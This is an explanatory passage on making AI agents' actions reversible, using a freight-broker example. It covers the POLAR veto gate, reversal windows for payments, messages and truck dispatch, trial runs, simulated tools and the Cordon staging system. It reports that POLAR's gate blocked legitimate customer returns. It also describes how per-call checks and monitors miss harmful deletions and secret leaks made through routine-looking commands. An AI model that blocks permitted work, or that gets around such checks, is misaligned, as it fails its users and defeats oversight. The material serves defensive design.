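The weight *w* is the person's confidence in the entry, and the loss is something like a cancellation fee. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches the entries for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action, and checks any conditions against the current data. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step. POLAR refuses the action if that score is below 0.80 or it can't find a complete sequence.

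Suppose that undoing a plan in the freight order takes three steps. Restoring the load record scores 1.00. Moving the pickup back in the broker's own schedule scores 0.99 if nobody has confirmed it yet. Cancelling the carrier has a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, so it scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The sequence scores min(1.00, 0.99, 0.855) = 0.855, and POLAR allows the plan. If the loss were 0.20, the cancellation would score 0.76 and POLAR would reject the plan. If the plan also included the text to the receiver, the sequence would score 0, whatever the other steps scored.

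Using the minimum instead of an average keeps the other steps from masking an irreversible one. But it doesn't add up costs, so ten bookings with ten cancellation fees also score 0.855. POLAR totals losses only to choose among sequences that have already passed.

The score is also coarser than it looks, taking only four values (1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81) across 979 sequences that POLAR approved. POLAR never tries out the undo steps, so a passing score means only that someone's description of the tools includes a way to undo the actions.

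### What happens when a gate vetoes by reversibility

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Six models completed 150 runs in each business with POLAR and 150 without it. The table shows the change in average task reward, the benchmark's measure of success.

| Model | Airline reward without POLAR | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
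|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

Reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. Weaker models had the largest gains, in the airline tasks, while reward fell in five of the six results for the two strongest models. In comparisons of matched runs of the same tasks, the 95% interval clearly excluded zero for four gains and four losses.

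Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate experiment with Qwen3 8B on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed every relation except T1. The airline had no T1 entries, so POLAR blocked almost every change the agent proposed. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Many of a weak agent's changes are presumably wrong, so blocking nearly all of them can help even without a model of what is reversible.

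The losses are easier to explain. Among the retail tools, POLAR most often blocked those that process returns and exchanges, which customers legitimately ask for. It blocked 150 attempts by gpt-oss-120B to process a return. Nobody labeled the blocked calls as right or wrong, so the share of mistaken refusals is unknown, but a customer service agent that can't accept returns will fail many tasks.

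Reversibility indicates how bad an agent's position would be if an action turned out to be wrong, but not how likely that is. The freight agent has to text the receiver and release a driver to do its job properly, so a gate that vetoes both actions prevents mistakes but also leaves the load on the dock. A low reversibility score is a good reason to check an action before its commit point, but not to refuse it outright. POLAR also has a mode that prompts the user for consent, but Kang and colleagues withheld the comparison with the veto because their archived results conflicted.

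### How common irreversible actions are

In the best available estimate, from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is compatible with 21.5% of tools in the registry being R4, because that figure counts tools rather than calls, and agents may read and edit files hundreds of times for every email they send.

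The 0.8% figure is uncertain because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and tasks with many small steps, such as repeated file edits, count more heavily in a sample of calls. Some of the actions may have been simulated. Claude could see the instructions and conversation behind each call but little of the wider systems that customers had built, so it could easily have mistaken the freight order's status change for an ordinary edit.

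A small share of calls can still affect a large share of tasks. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 50 calls would have a 33% chance (1 − 0.992⁵⁰) of including at least one. In practice, a coding agent may go weeks without an irreversible action, while the freight agent takes one on almost every load, so operators should count the irreversible calls their own agents make.

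### Reversibility and severity

How easily an action can be reversed doesn't determine how much harm it can do. Anthropic also had Claude score the risk of groups of similar calls from 1 to 10. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, although looking up a record leaves it unchanged. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, although a reminder can't be unsent. The scores are rough and useful mainly for comparison, but a scale based only on whether stored data changes would rank these actions in the opposite order.

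Compensation also takes time, and the harm can happen in the meantime. Suppose the agent cancels the wrong carrier and the broker rebooks it two hours later for a $150 fee. The cancellation was R2 because it had a known remedy at a known price. But if the load was a part that a factory needed that morning, the production line has already stopped, and paying the fee doesn't make up for the factory's loss. By contrast, a text thanking the receiver for unloading the truck is R4, but the agent could send such texts all year without review and harm no one.

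The inventory therefore needs a separate column for the worst harm an action could plausibly do before someone reverses it, and often a limit on the amount. If the agent books the replacement carrier at $18,500 instead of $1,850, the booking is still R2, with the same $150 cancellation fee. But if nobody notices until the carrier has delivered the load and sent its bill, the error costs the broker $16,650.

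## What can be taken back in payments, messages and dispatch

The $150 cancellation fee in the freight order is invented. In a real inventory, such figures must come from contracts, payment rulebooks and providers' terms. These documents determine the *reversal window*, the time during which the broker can still undo an action at a known and acceptable cost. A button marked "Recall" in the software can be misleading about that window, because it may stop the action or may only send a request that somebody else can refuse.

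### Card payments

A card payment can have two stages. The merchant first authorizes it, which reserves the money, and later captures it, which collects the money. Hotels often authorize the full bill before a guest arrives and capture it at checkout, according to *Place a hold on a payment method* in Stripe's developer documentation.

Before capture, the merchant can void the authorization. Stripe's *Payment capture strategies* explains that a void moves no money, so the merchant avoids a refund and its fees. After capture, the merchant can only refund the customer, which is compensation rather than rollback.

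The window for an online payment is usually seven days, but only four days and 18 hours for Visa payments that the merchant starts without the customer. These could easily include charges an agent makes to saved cards overnight. In-person payments on Mastercard, American Express and Discover have a two-day window. Developers don't need to build these numbers into an agent, because Stripe attaches the actual expiry time to each charge.

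If nobody captures the payment in time, Stripe releases the money and cancels the payment. This default works well for payments held for review, since the customer isn't charged if the reviewer never answers. Stripe is also testing an option that captures the payment automatically about six hours before the authorization expires. This helps shops that forget to collect, but in an approval system it would charge the customer even if the reviewer never answered.

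Capturing too little can also be hard to fix. Most payments allow only one capture, and a partial capture releases the rest of the reserved money. An agent that captures $185 instead of $1,850 would need a new payment for the difference.

Only the merchant controls the window between authorization and capture, so it protects a retailer whose agent charges customers but not a broker whose agent pays a carrier by card. The broker passes its commit point when its card is authorized, because the carrier then decides whether to capture the payment.

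### ACH reversals

Many US businesses pay one another through the automated clearing house (ACH), a network that moves payments between bank accounts in batches. *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* (Benton, 2025) explains that ordinary ACH transfers take one to three business days. Same-day service also exists. The broker can stop a payment for free until its bank sends the batch, if the bank's cutoff allows it. After that, the main remedy is a reversal.

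Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*, from the organization that writes the network's rules, lists the permitted reasons:

- The payment was a duplicate.
- It went to the wrong recipient.
- The amount was wrong.
- The date was wrong, meaning that a debit was too early or a credit too late.
- It was one of certain payments connected with an employee's departure.

The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of the original settlement. Stockman Bank's customer guide, *Reversals*, adds that the sender must act within 24 hours of discovering the error. The reversal must also be for the full original amount, so if the agent pays $4,000 instead of $400, the broker has to reverse all $4,000 and then send the correct $400.

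A change of plan is not on the list of permitted reasons. If the original truck turns up on time after all, the broker no longer needs the second truck, but the agent's $400 payment still had the intended recipient, amount and date. A reversal would be improper, and the carrier's bank could send it back within two banking days. The broker would have to ask the carrier to return the money.

A recovery program that reverses the payment whenever a load falls through would therefore break the rules repeatedly. Nacha's heaviest penalties, up to $500,000 per occurrence, are for willful or reckless violations that involve at least 500 payments or a total of at least $500,000. An automated program could reach 500 payments without anyone at the brokerage noticing a pattern, although Nacha would still have to judge the violations willful or reckless.

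Even a proper reversal can fail. Increase's *ACH Reversals*, a developer guide from a company that sells access to bank payments, says that a reversal is another transfer, which the receiving bank can return. Stockman Bank warns that the receiving bank doesn't have to post a reversal if it would overdraw the payee's account or if the account is closed. So the five-day deadline is little use if the payee withdraws the money on the first day.

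Since April 2025, the recipient's bank has also had to respond within 10 banking days when the sender's bank asks for a return. The sender's bank may ask for any reason, including a change of plan, but the recipient's bank may refuse.

### Wires and instant payments

A sender can freely cancel a wire transfer only until the bank accepts the order, which may happen very quickly. New York's statute, *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires that the bank have a reasonable opportunity to act on the cancellation before it accepts the order. The cancellation must also pass any security procedure that the sender and the bank use, so an agent that can order a wire but can't authenticate a cancellation can't rely on being able to cancel.

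After acceptance, the sender generally needs the bank's agreement. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment too, agreement isn't enough without one of these grounds:

- Nobody authorized the payment.
- It duplicated an earlier payment.
- It went to someone who wasn't entitled to it.
- It was more than the recipient was entitled to.

Unless a contract or system rule provides otherwise, a sender whose bank agrees to cancel a payment must cover the bank's losses and expenses, including reasonable attorney's fees, even if the cancellation fails. If it succeeds, the recipient's bank may recover the money from the recipient only as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows.

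Instant payments are even harder to take back. Benton lists the two US systems, the Federal Reserve's FedNow and The Clearing House's RTP, as irrevocable. As of September 2025, each allowed payments of up to $10 million. The federal regulation *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (eCFR, 2022) requires the recipient's bank to pay the recipient immediately after accepting the payment. It also bars senders from dating a FedNow payment for a later day unless the Federal Reserve Bank agrees in writing. A broker that wants a ten-minute hold therefore has to build it into its own software or arrange it with its bank.

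A FedNow "return request" is only a message asking for the money back. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) advise sending it within 60 days of settlement, a limit that does not apply to fraud cases. The recipient's bank may return all of the money, part of it or none. The procedures recommend an answer by midnight Eastern time on the next business day, or within ten business days if the bank has to investigate.

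Benton explains that consumers keep their federal rights to refunds for unauthorized transfers and certain errors, even when their bank can't recover the money through FedNow. These rights cover accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so they don't help a freight broker paying from a business account.

An EU regulation published on EUR-Lex requires instant transfers in euros to reach the payee within ten seconds. If the payer's bank gets no confirmation in that time, it must immediately restore the payer's account. It must also tell the payer whether the money arrived. An agent should wait for that answer before trying again, because a payment it assumes has failed may have gone through.

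Taking the money back is much slower. The European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) distinguishes two procedures, whose names are easy to confuse:

| | Recall | Request for recall by the originator |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Duplicate, technical error or fraud | Wrong account number, wrong amount or no stated reason |
| Deadline to ask | 10 banking days, or 13 months for fraud | 13 months after the payer's account was debited |
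| Who can agree | The payee, or the payee's bank if law or an agreement permits | The payee |
| Deadline to answer | 15 banking days | 15 banking days |

Unlike an ACH reversal, the second procedure can cover a change of plan. But if the payee ignores the request, the payee's bank must refuse it, and that refusal can take three weeks even when the payment arrived in ten seconds. A bank that returns the money may charge a fee, which can include losses from converting currency. The European Central Bank (2025) lists a limit of one recall per instant transfer among the changes in the 2025 rulebook. CFONB's *SEPA Credit Transfer Reversal AOS Short Presentation* (2025), from a French banking standards body, describes a recall as a refund request that requires a lot of manual work.

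### Checks and delays before the money moves

European rules give payers more help before a transfer than after it. Since October 9, 2025, most banks in the euro area have had to check the payee's name against the name on the account before the payer authorizes a transfer. If the names almost match, the bank shows the payer the name on the account. If they don't match, it warns that the money may go to someone else.

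Under the regulation on EUR-Lex, the check must not prevent the payer from authorizing the transfer. An agent could therefore proceed despite a warning, and the bank would generally not be liable for the misdirected payment. The bank would have to refund the payer if it failed to offer the check and the payment was misdirected as a result. The agent's software should pass any mismatch to the gate, which can hold the payment. Business customers can opt out of the check for batches of payments, so an auditor should find out whether the broker has.

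The name check doesn't detect a wrong amount, but a spending limit can block one that is too large. On request, banks must let customers set a maximum for instant transfers, either per day or per payment. With a limit of €500 per payment, an agent that adds a zero to €400 can't send €4,000. The customer may change the limit at any time before placing an order, so the agent's account must not have access to that setting.

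In the UK, rules in force since October 30, 2024 let the payer's bank delay a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day (Regulation Tomorrow, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, 2024). The delay may last no longer than needed and must end by the close of the fourth business day after the bank received the order (EMM Legal, *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*). The bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs the payer to do.

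A bank can use the four-day delay only when it suspects fraud, and *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, requires an objective factual foundation for that suspicion. The delay might help if a fake carrier tricked the broker's agent into paying, but if the agent picked the wrong carrier by itself, there is no fraud and the bank has no grounds to wait.

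FedNow's regulation similarly lets the recipient's bank take extra time if it has reasonable cause to believe the recipient isn't entitled or permitted to receive the payment. In both systems the bank decides whether to use the delay, so the broker shouldn't record it as part of its own reversal window.

### Messages

Gmail's "Undo Send" holds an email for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the user's setting, and lets the user cancel it during that time. It can't retrieve an email that has already been sent. The hold applies only in Gmail's own apps. An agent that sends email through Gmail's API gets no such delay, just as PocketOS got no 48-hour wait when its agent deleted a volume through Railway's API.

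Microsoft Outlook can recall a delivered message by removing it from the recipient's mailbox. This works only when the sender and recipient have Microsoft accounts in the same organization, because that organization controls both mailboxes. The broker could recall a wrong instruction to its own night shift, but not one to the receiver. Recall can remove messages that people have already read, but it can't undo anything they did after reading them.

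An ordinary text message can't be recalled once it is sent. Some messaging services let a business schedule a text and cancel it before it goes out, which is again a hold. Apple lets iMessage users unsend a message for up to two minutes, but most automated business texts don't use iMessage. An app's operator can often replace or remove a push notification on a user's phone, though this helps only if nobody has seen the first version.

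The false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018 illustrates the gap between stopping a message and correcting it. At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, an officer at the state's emergency management agency sent phones and broadcasters across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, which said that it was not a drill. The agency was running a drill, and the Federal Communications Commission found that the officer had mistaken a recorded exercise message for news of a real attack.

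The software had shown the officer a prompt to confirm the alert. The prompt could have caught an accidental click, but it made no difference here because the officer thought a missile was coming.

The agency cancelled the alert within about five minutes, which stopped further transmission but sent nothing to the people who had already received it. The agency hadn't prepared a correction or a procedure for a false alert, and its staff had to work out which kind of message they could use. The correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. By then people had sheltered and called their families to say goodbye.

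A broker's texts are far less serious, but the same two steps apply. Removing a text from the queue protects only people who haven't received it yet. The others need a correction, which the broker can send sooner if someone has written it beforehand.

### Trucks and drivers

In the standard electronic messages used in US trucking, a tender is message 204 and the carrier's answer is message 990. The broker can normally withdraw the tender for free until the carrier accepts it, but automated acceptance may take less than a second.

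The format also includes a cancellation message, which the broker can send after acceptance. The carrier's computer may process it without error and remove the load from its schedule, but the broker may still owe what is commonly called a TONU ("truck ordered, not used") fee. No general rule sets the amount, so the figure in the inventory has to come from the contract or the rate confirmation, the document that records the agreed price for a load. The fee may also depend on whether the truck has already left.

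Same-city courier services often charge for cancellations in similar stages. Cancelling may be free until the company assigns a courier, cost part of the price while the courier is on the way, and cost the full price after pickup. The stages and amounts vary by company and contract, so the agent should check the delivery's current status before assuming that cancellation is free.

A fee can't restore the working time a driver loses through a mistaken release. Under US federal rules, a truck driver carrying goods may drive for at most 11 hours, and only within 14 hours of coming on duty. The driver generally needs 10 consecutive hours off to regain the full allowance. Going off duty for a shorter time doesn't ordinarily pause the 14-hour clock, with exceptions that include one for drivers who split their rest using a sleeper berth.

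Suppose the agent releases a rested driver by mistake at 6 a.m., and the broker calls the driver back at 7. The real load is ready at noon. The driver's 14 hours began at 6, so driving has to end by 8 p.m., which leaves eight hours for the trip. Without the mistake, the driver could have come on duty at noon with all 14 hours available. If the trip needs nine hours, the driver can't finish it that day because of the one-hour error. The broker can pay for the wasted fuel and the driver's time but can't restore the lost hours.

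### When software can cancel and a contract can't

Sometimes the operator has full technical control but no right to undo an action. *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is the leading example.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it with its own program. In April 2017, its staff changed some passwords without updating that program, which then stopped placing new orders. With few orders left on the exchange, the platform's software treated some customers' borrowing as inadequately secured and started closing their positions by buying the cryptocurrency ether at whatever price was available.

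B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when market data was missing. The usual price was about 0.04 bitcoin. The platform's software bought at the fallback price, so B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine's chief technology officer noticed the trades the next day and rolled them back in the exchange's records. But Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible, and B2C2 sued. The court held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract.

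Quoine argued that the trades were void because of an obvious mistake. Under Singapore law, that argument depends on what the other party knew, but no person at either company had agreed to the individual trades. The majority therefore considered what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the fallback price to protect B2C2 and hadn't expected anyone to trade at it by mistake. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have allowed the reversal because any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have known at once that something was badly wrong.

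The programs in the case were deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same output, so it made some sense to treat them as carrying out their programmer's intentions. The majority's test is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, which may agree to a price that no programmer considered.

In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 states have adopted, confirms that computer programs can form a contract even if no person reviews it. The act uses the term "electronic agent" for any automated means of acting without human review, which covers far more than AI. It also has a rule for errors, but this protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. The individual can escape the result if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also:

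1. promptly report the error and the lack of any intention to be bound;
2. take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, or destroy it if the other side asks;
3. not have used it or benefited from it.

For a broker, this rule mostly protects the other party. If a carrier's dispatcher types the wrong price while negotiating with the broker's agent, the dispatcher may be able to withdraw. The broker can prevent this by having its agent show the terms and ask for confirmation. The parties can't agree in advance to waive the dispatcher's right.

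If the broker's own agent makes the error, this protection doesn't apply. The result then depends on the contract and the general law of mistake, under which US courts may release the party that made the error if the other side had reason to know about it. A carrier's dispatcher who sees $18,500 for an $1,850 trip probably has reason to know the price is wrong. If the carrier's software accepted the price automatically, it is much less clear who knew what.

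The act also says that if two companies agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that company can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. For example, a broker and a carrier could agree that both will confirm any price above $5,000.

Whether the broker has grounds to cancel a wire also depends on the contract. If the agent books the truck at $1,850 but wires $18,500, the broker has a ground for cancelling because the carrier received more than it was entitled to. If the agent booked the truck at $18,500, the payment matches the contract, and the broker would have to get out of the contract before it could argue that the payment was too large.

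### The order of the four freight steps

The table lists these windows. The terms for trucks and messages vary by provider, so those entries describe what to look for.

| Action | Last moment to stop it for free | Undoing it afterward | What may never come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge a customer's card | Before capture, usually within 7 days online | Refund, possibly with fees | The fees |
| Send an ACH payment | Before the bank sends the batch | Reversal within 5 banking days, for listed errors only | Money the payee has withdrawn |
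| Send a US wire | Before the bank accepts the order | Bank's agreement, sometimes with legal costs | Money the law or the bank can't recover |
| Send a FedNow payment | Before the order goes to the bank | A request that the other bank may refuse | Whatever the payee keeps |
| Send a euro instant transfer | Before authorization | A request with a 15-banking-day answer period | Fees and whatever the payee keeps |
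| Send an email from Gmail's apps | 5 to 30 seconds after pressing "Send" | A correction | The recipient's knowledge of the first message |
| Send a text | Before the messaging service sends it | A correction | The same, and anything the reader did because of it |
| Tender a load | Before the carrier accepts | The contract's cancellation fee | Time lost on the wrong carrier |
| Release a driver | Before the driver gets the signal | A call to the driver, perhaps with a fee | Duty hours and fuel |

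The agent proposed to book the carrier, release the driver, text the receiver and then pay the fuel advance. Gray's rule is to delay actions that can't be undone as long as possible, but the steps also depend on one another.

The booking has to come first because without a carrier there is no driver to release and nobody to pay. It is also the cheapest step to undo, at a known price of $150. The text should be sent only after the other three steps have worked.

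Whether to pay or release the driver first is less obvious. The driver needs diesel that day, so an ordinary ACH transfer is too slow, and even a same-day one may be. With FedNow, the broker gets confirmation within seconds but has no right to get the money back. If the broker pays first and the release fails, some of the $400 may be lost. If it releases the driver first and the payment fails, the driver may be on the road without money for fuel, using up duty hours.

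A rough calculation helps. Let *p* be the chance that the payment fails and *L* the cost of having already released the driver. Let *q* be the chance that the release fails and *r* the share of the advance that the carrier wouldn't return. Paying first is cheaper if

*q* × *r* × $400 < *p* × *L*

Suppose that with a carrier the broker knows, both chances are 2%, the unreturned share is 25% and a wasted release costs $300. Paying first then has an expected cost of $2, and releasing first $6. These numbers are invented, and a broker should use its own records. If an unknown carrier has a 10% chance of taking the money and disappearing, paying first would cost $40 on average, so the broker should release the driver first and pay only after pickup.

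A different payment method could remove most of this problem. If the broker's fuel card company issues codes that can be cancelled, the broker can take back the $400 until the driver uses the code at the pump.

For the known carrier, the order is therefore booking, payment, driver release, then the text. If the payment fails, the broker loses at most the $150 fee. In the agent's original order, the same failure would come after the driver had set off and the receiver had read the text.

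| Step | When it may commit | What the broker may lose by stopping after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Book the carrier | After the checks on all four steps | $150 |
| 2. Pay the fuel advance | After the carrier accepts and its account details match | $150 and up to $400 |
| 3. Release the driver | After the bank confirms that the payment arrived | The same, plus fuel and duty hours |
| 4. Text the receiver | After the driver confirms the departure | The same, plus the cost of plans the receiver has changed |

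## Trying the task on a copy before anything changes

In the reordered freight plan, the broker books the carrier only after checking all four steps. The broker can do some of that checking by running the plan on a copy of the system, where it has no real effect. A trial run could expose a wrong load number, a price of $18,500 or an automatic rule that texts the receiver, but only if the copy includes the part of the system where the problem would appear.

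### What each kind of trial reveals

| Method | What runs | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The real tool, which stops before making changes | Which files or records the tool would change | Effects the tool's developer left out, and reactions in other systems |
| Database branch or file overlay | The real command, on a private copy | The exact changes to the copied data | Anything that happens outside the copy |
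| Provider's test mode | The provider's software, with test accounts | Formatting errors, and how the agent handles a refusal | Whether the real payment or booking would succeed |
| Simulated tool | A program or language model that makes up a reply | How the agent would react to that reply | What the real carrier or customer will do |

Some tools offer a *dry run*, which lists the changes they would make without making them. Git's `clean` command, for example, deletes files that Git isn't tracking, but with the option `-n` it only lists them. A dry run needs few resources and uses current data.

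*Prefix Executability* (2026) shows what such a check can cover. It scores an agent's plan by testing each call in the state that the previous calls would have left, stopping at the first one that fails. A call counts as executable if the tool is available, the inputs fit its schema, all stated preconditions hold, and any value taken from an earlier step exists and has the right type.

Testing the calls in sequence matters for the freight order because the fuel advance needs the carrier's account details, which the broker may not have until the carrier accepts the booking. If the broker dry-ran each call separately against the unchanged system, the payment would fail even if it would work after the booking. Even a perfect score means only that the plan could run, and a plan that pays $400 to the wrong carrier could also run.

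Blockchains are unusually well suited to trial runs, because their balances and program code are usually public and the programs are deterministic. A freight broker, by contrast, can't simulate a carrier's dispatcher this way. *ChainClaw* (2026) describes an agent system that must simulate every irreversible blockchain action before executing it. The model that proposes actions can't sign them. If the simulated result is unsafe, the model has to plan again. Otherwise fixed rules screen the result, and the user sees what the transaction would do and cost before signing. The system also flags incomplete blockchain data, which is good practice for any preview.

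A *database branch* starts with the same data as the original and then stores its own changes separately. A *file overlay* does the same for files. Because the agent's command runs on the copy, the broker can inspect its actual effect, whatever the command looked like. In the staging cleanup that Kaya and colleagues' defenses missed, a branch would have shown which rows the command would delete, but someone would still have had to recognize that they were the wrong ones.

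Copies also let an agent make mistakes and try again. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that works in cycles of exploring, executing and validating. If a cycle fails validation, the system discards the cycle's changes and keeps its intermediate results out of the agent's memory, so later attempts don't build on them. The agent scored 10.6% higher than the best existing agents on the paper's benchmarks. That gain came from the whole design, including its methods for checking the agent's confidence, so it doesn't measure how much the copies contributed.

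Testing the freight order on a branch of the broker's database could make it look safer than it is. The agent sets the load to "assigned" in the branch, and only that word changes. The transport software contains the rules that order the truck, send the load to the driver's app, text the receiver and pay the advance, but it is still connected to the live database and doesn't react to the branch. To see those effects, the broker has to copy the transport software and its rules too, and replace each outside connection with a program that records messages without sending them. The trial would then show that one edit causes all four outside effects.

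Many payment and messaging companies offer a test mode, which accepts requests in the usual format but moves no money and contacts no customers. Developers can often choose the reply, such as a declined payment, and see whether the agent stops, retries or pays twice. But these replies are scripted, so a successful test payment doesn't mean that the recipient's real account is open.

### Simulated tools

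If a tool has no dry run, copy or test mode, a language model can simulate it. ToolEmu (2023) was an early system that did this. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of such simulators, gives the example of a web agent about to click "Purchase". The agent can first have a model predict the next page, then change its plan if the prediction includes an error or an unexpected charge.

The prediction can only be as good as the information behind it. *EnvACE* (2026), which describes a method for training agents with simulated tools, includes the instructions for its simulator. The simulating model receives the list of permitted tools, the tool's schema, earlier calls and their results, and the conversation so far. It checks the call's format and then writes a result. In the freight order, none of this information would determine whether a particular carrier accepts the load, so a simulated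 "accepted at $1,850" would be a guess, even though it looks exactly like a real confirmation.

A simulator's replies can also contradict its records. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a system in which a model proposes both a tool's reply and the resulting change to the simulated records. The software tries the change on a copy of those records. If the change breaks the rules, the software discards it but keeps the reply, so an agent could read that its booking succeeded when the simulated records contain no booking. This may be acceptable for predicting replies, but anyone using such a simulator as a safety check should inspect the records as well as the reply.

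One remedy is to have the simulator report when it can't predict a result. A simulator prompt printed in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tells it to answer "effect uncertain" rather than assume success. A gate can then hold the action, which it would have no reason to do if the simulator had wrongly predicted success. If the agent has already tried the same method on the same target without effect, the simulator should normally predict another failure.

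It is less clear that agents use these predictions well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026) found that agents made poor use of simulation when they could choose whether to simulate an action before taking it. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the November paper with the "effect uncertain" prompt also found little benefit, at least for agents that already had tutorials. Neither paper tested simulation as a safety gate, but their results are a reason to have the gate run a trial before every irreversible action, as ChainClaw does, rather than let the agent choose.

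Simulated tools are more useful before the agent goes into service. The broker could put it through a hundred invented cases in which the carrier accepts and then backs out, the bank doesn't answer, or the receiver replies that the dock is closed. These trials would show how the agent behaves when things go wrong, which the broker could otherwise learn only from real loads.

### How Cordon stages a whole task

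Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues that checks a whole task before releasing its effects, combines a private copy with an outbox. It works in six steps:

1. **Intercept the tool calls.** Cordon replaces the function that normally runs the agent's tools. Every call that could change something must belong to a transaction, which covers the whole task and may last for many turns. If a tool can't describe what it affects, Cordon rejects the call or records that it went outside the system's control.
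2. **Make local changes in a shadow state.** File edits and deletions go to a private copy. The agent sees its own changes when it reads the files again, but nobody else does. Commands run in a temporary copy of the working folder, by default without network access, and Cordon then lists every file that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. **Track which result led to which.** Cordon gives each tool result an identifier. When the agent uses that result in a summary, a file or a message, Cordon records the link. If the freight agent summarized a confidential customer list and put the summary in a text to a carrier, the text would still be linked to the list, even if it didn't quote a single line.
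4. **Stage the outside effects.** Messages and requests to other services wait in the outbox.
5. **Check the task as a whole.** Cordon examines the links, the agent's permissions, the changed files and the waiting messages together.
6. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon copies the approved changes into the real workspace and releases the approved effects. If it fails, Cordon discards the shadow state and cancels whatever is still waiting.

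Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a task *T* as

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Here *E* is the set of outside effects, *W* the local writes and *D* the local deletions. *C*ₜ is the set of conditions at time *t*: the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy. The symbol ∧ means "and". Cordon may commit only if the task meets the current conditions, no outside effect has gone out yet, and every local change can still be reversed.

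The guarantee depends on the developer describing each tool correctly. If the developer declares the change to "assigned" as a local write but the tool sends it straight to the transport software, the truck is on its way before Cordon reaches step 5.

The shadow copy is also incomplete. Larger working folders take longer to copy, so Cordon's snapshots leave out some folders that change often, including the ones that hold Git's history and installed packages. A trial that depends on those folders may not match the real run.

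### Why harmless steps need a joint check

One of Chen and colleagues' test cases is a cleanup command in a workspace where the agent is allowed to delete files. A sandbox that checks only whether each file is in a permitted folder would accept every deletion. Cordon runs the command in the shadow state, counts more deletions than the policy allows, and discards them all. Only the total reveals the danger, because no single deletion is a problem and the agent issues just one command, so there is no suspicious series of calls to detect.

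Likewise, if the freight agent is allowed to pay a $400 advance to any approved carrier, a gate that checks each payment separately could approve forty advances for a single load.

In another case, the agent is investigating a problem with a checkout page. It reads a setup note and runs a helper command that seems routine, but the command also writes to the configuration of SSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. Approving the command by name would miss this change, but running it in the shadow state produces a list of changed files that includes the SSH configuration.

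Chen and colleagues also give a general argument for joint checks. Let *H* be everything that happened during a task, and let π_M(*H*) be the part that a particular check *M* can see. Suppose that a harmful history *H* and a harmless one *H*′ look the same to that check:

π_M(*H*) = π_M(*H*′)

The check can't reliably tell a harmful task from a harmless one when both give it the same input. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, it must either allow the harmful task or block the harmless one. A more accurate model doesn't help, because the input doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

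The text "Your load will arrive at 4:00" reads the same whether or not a carrier has accepted the load. To catch cases where it is sent without an accepted booking, a check needs the booking result as well as the outgoing message.

A joint check still needs the right rule. If the limit were 50 deleted files, an agent could delete three files containing the company's accounts and pass. A limit on the number of files catches unusually large deletions, but protecting a few valuable files requires a different rule.

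### The containment test

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, made by combining nine kinds of existing defense with five kinds of risk. The risks were changes to sensitive files, the same changes made through a command, secrets in outgoing messages, data derived from secrets and sent out by a command, and mass deletions. With no defense, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45.

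| Defense | Stopped before commit | Detected only after commit | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters modeled on existing defenses | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The adapters' failures fit the argument about limited views. Checks on prompts and tool descriptions stopped some obviously dangerous writes but missed others that looked like routine housekeeping. Sandboxes and output filters didn't link an approved reading of a secret to a later message. Monitors that reviewed the record afterward detected the harm, but too late to prevent it.

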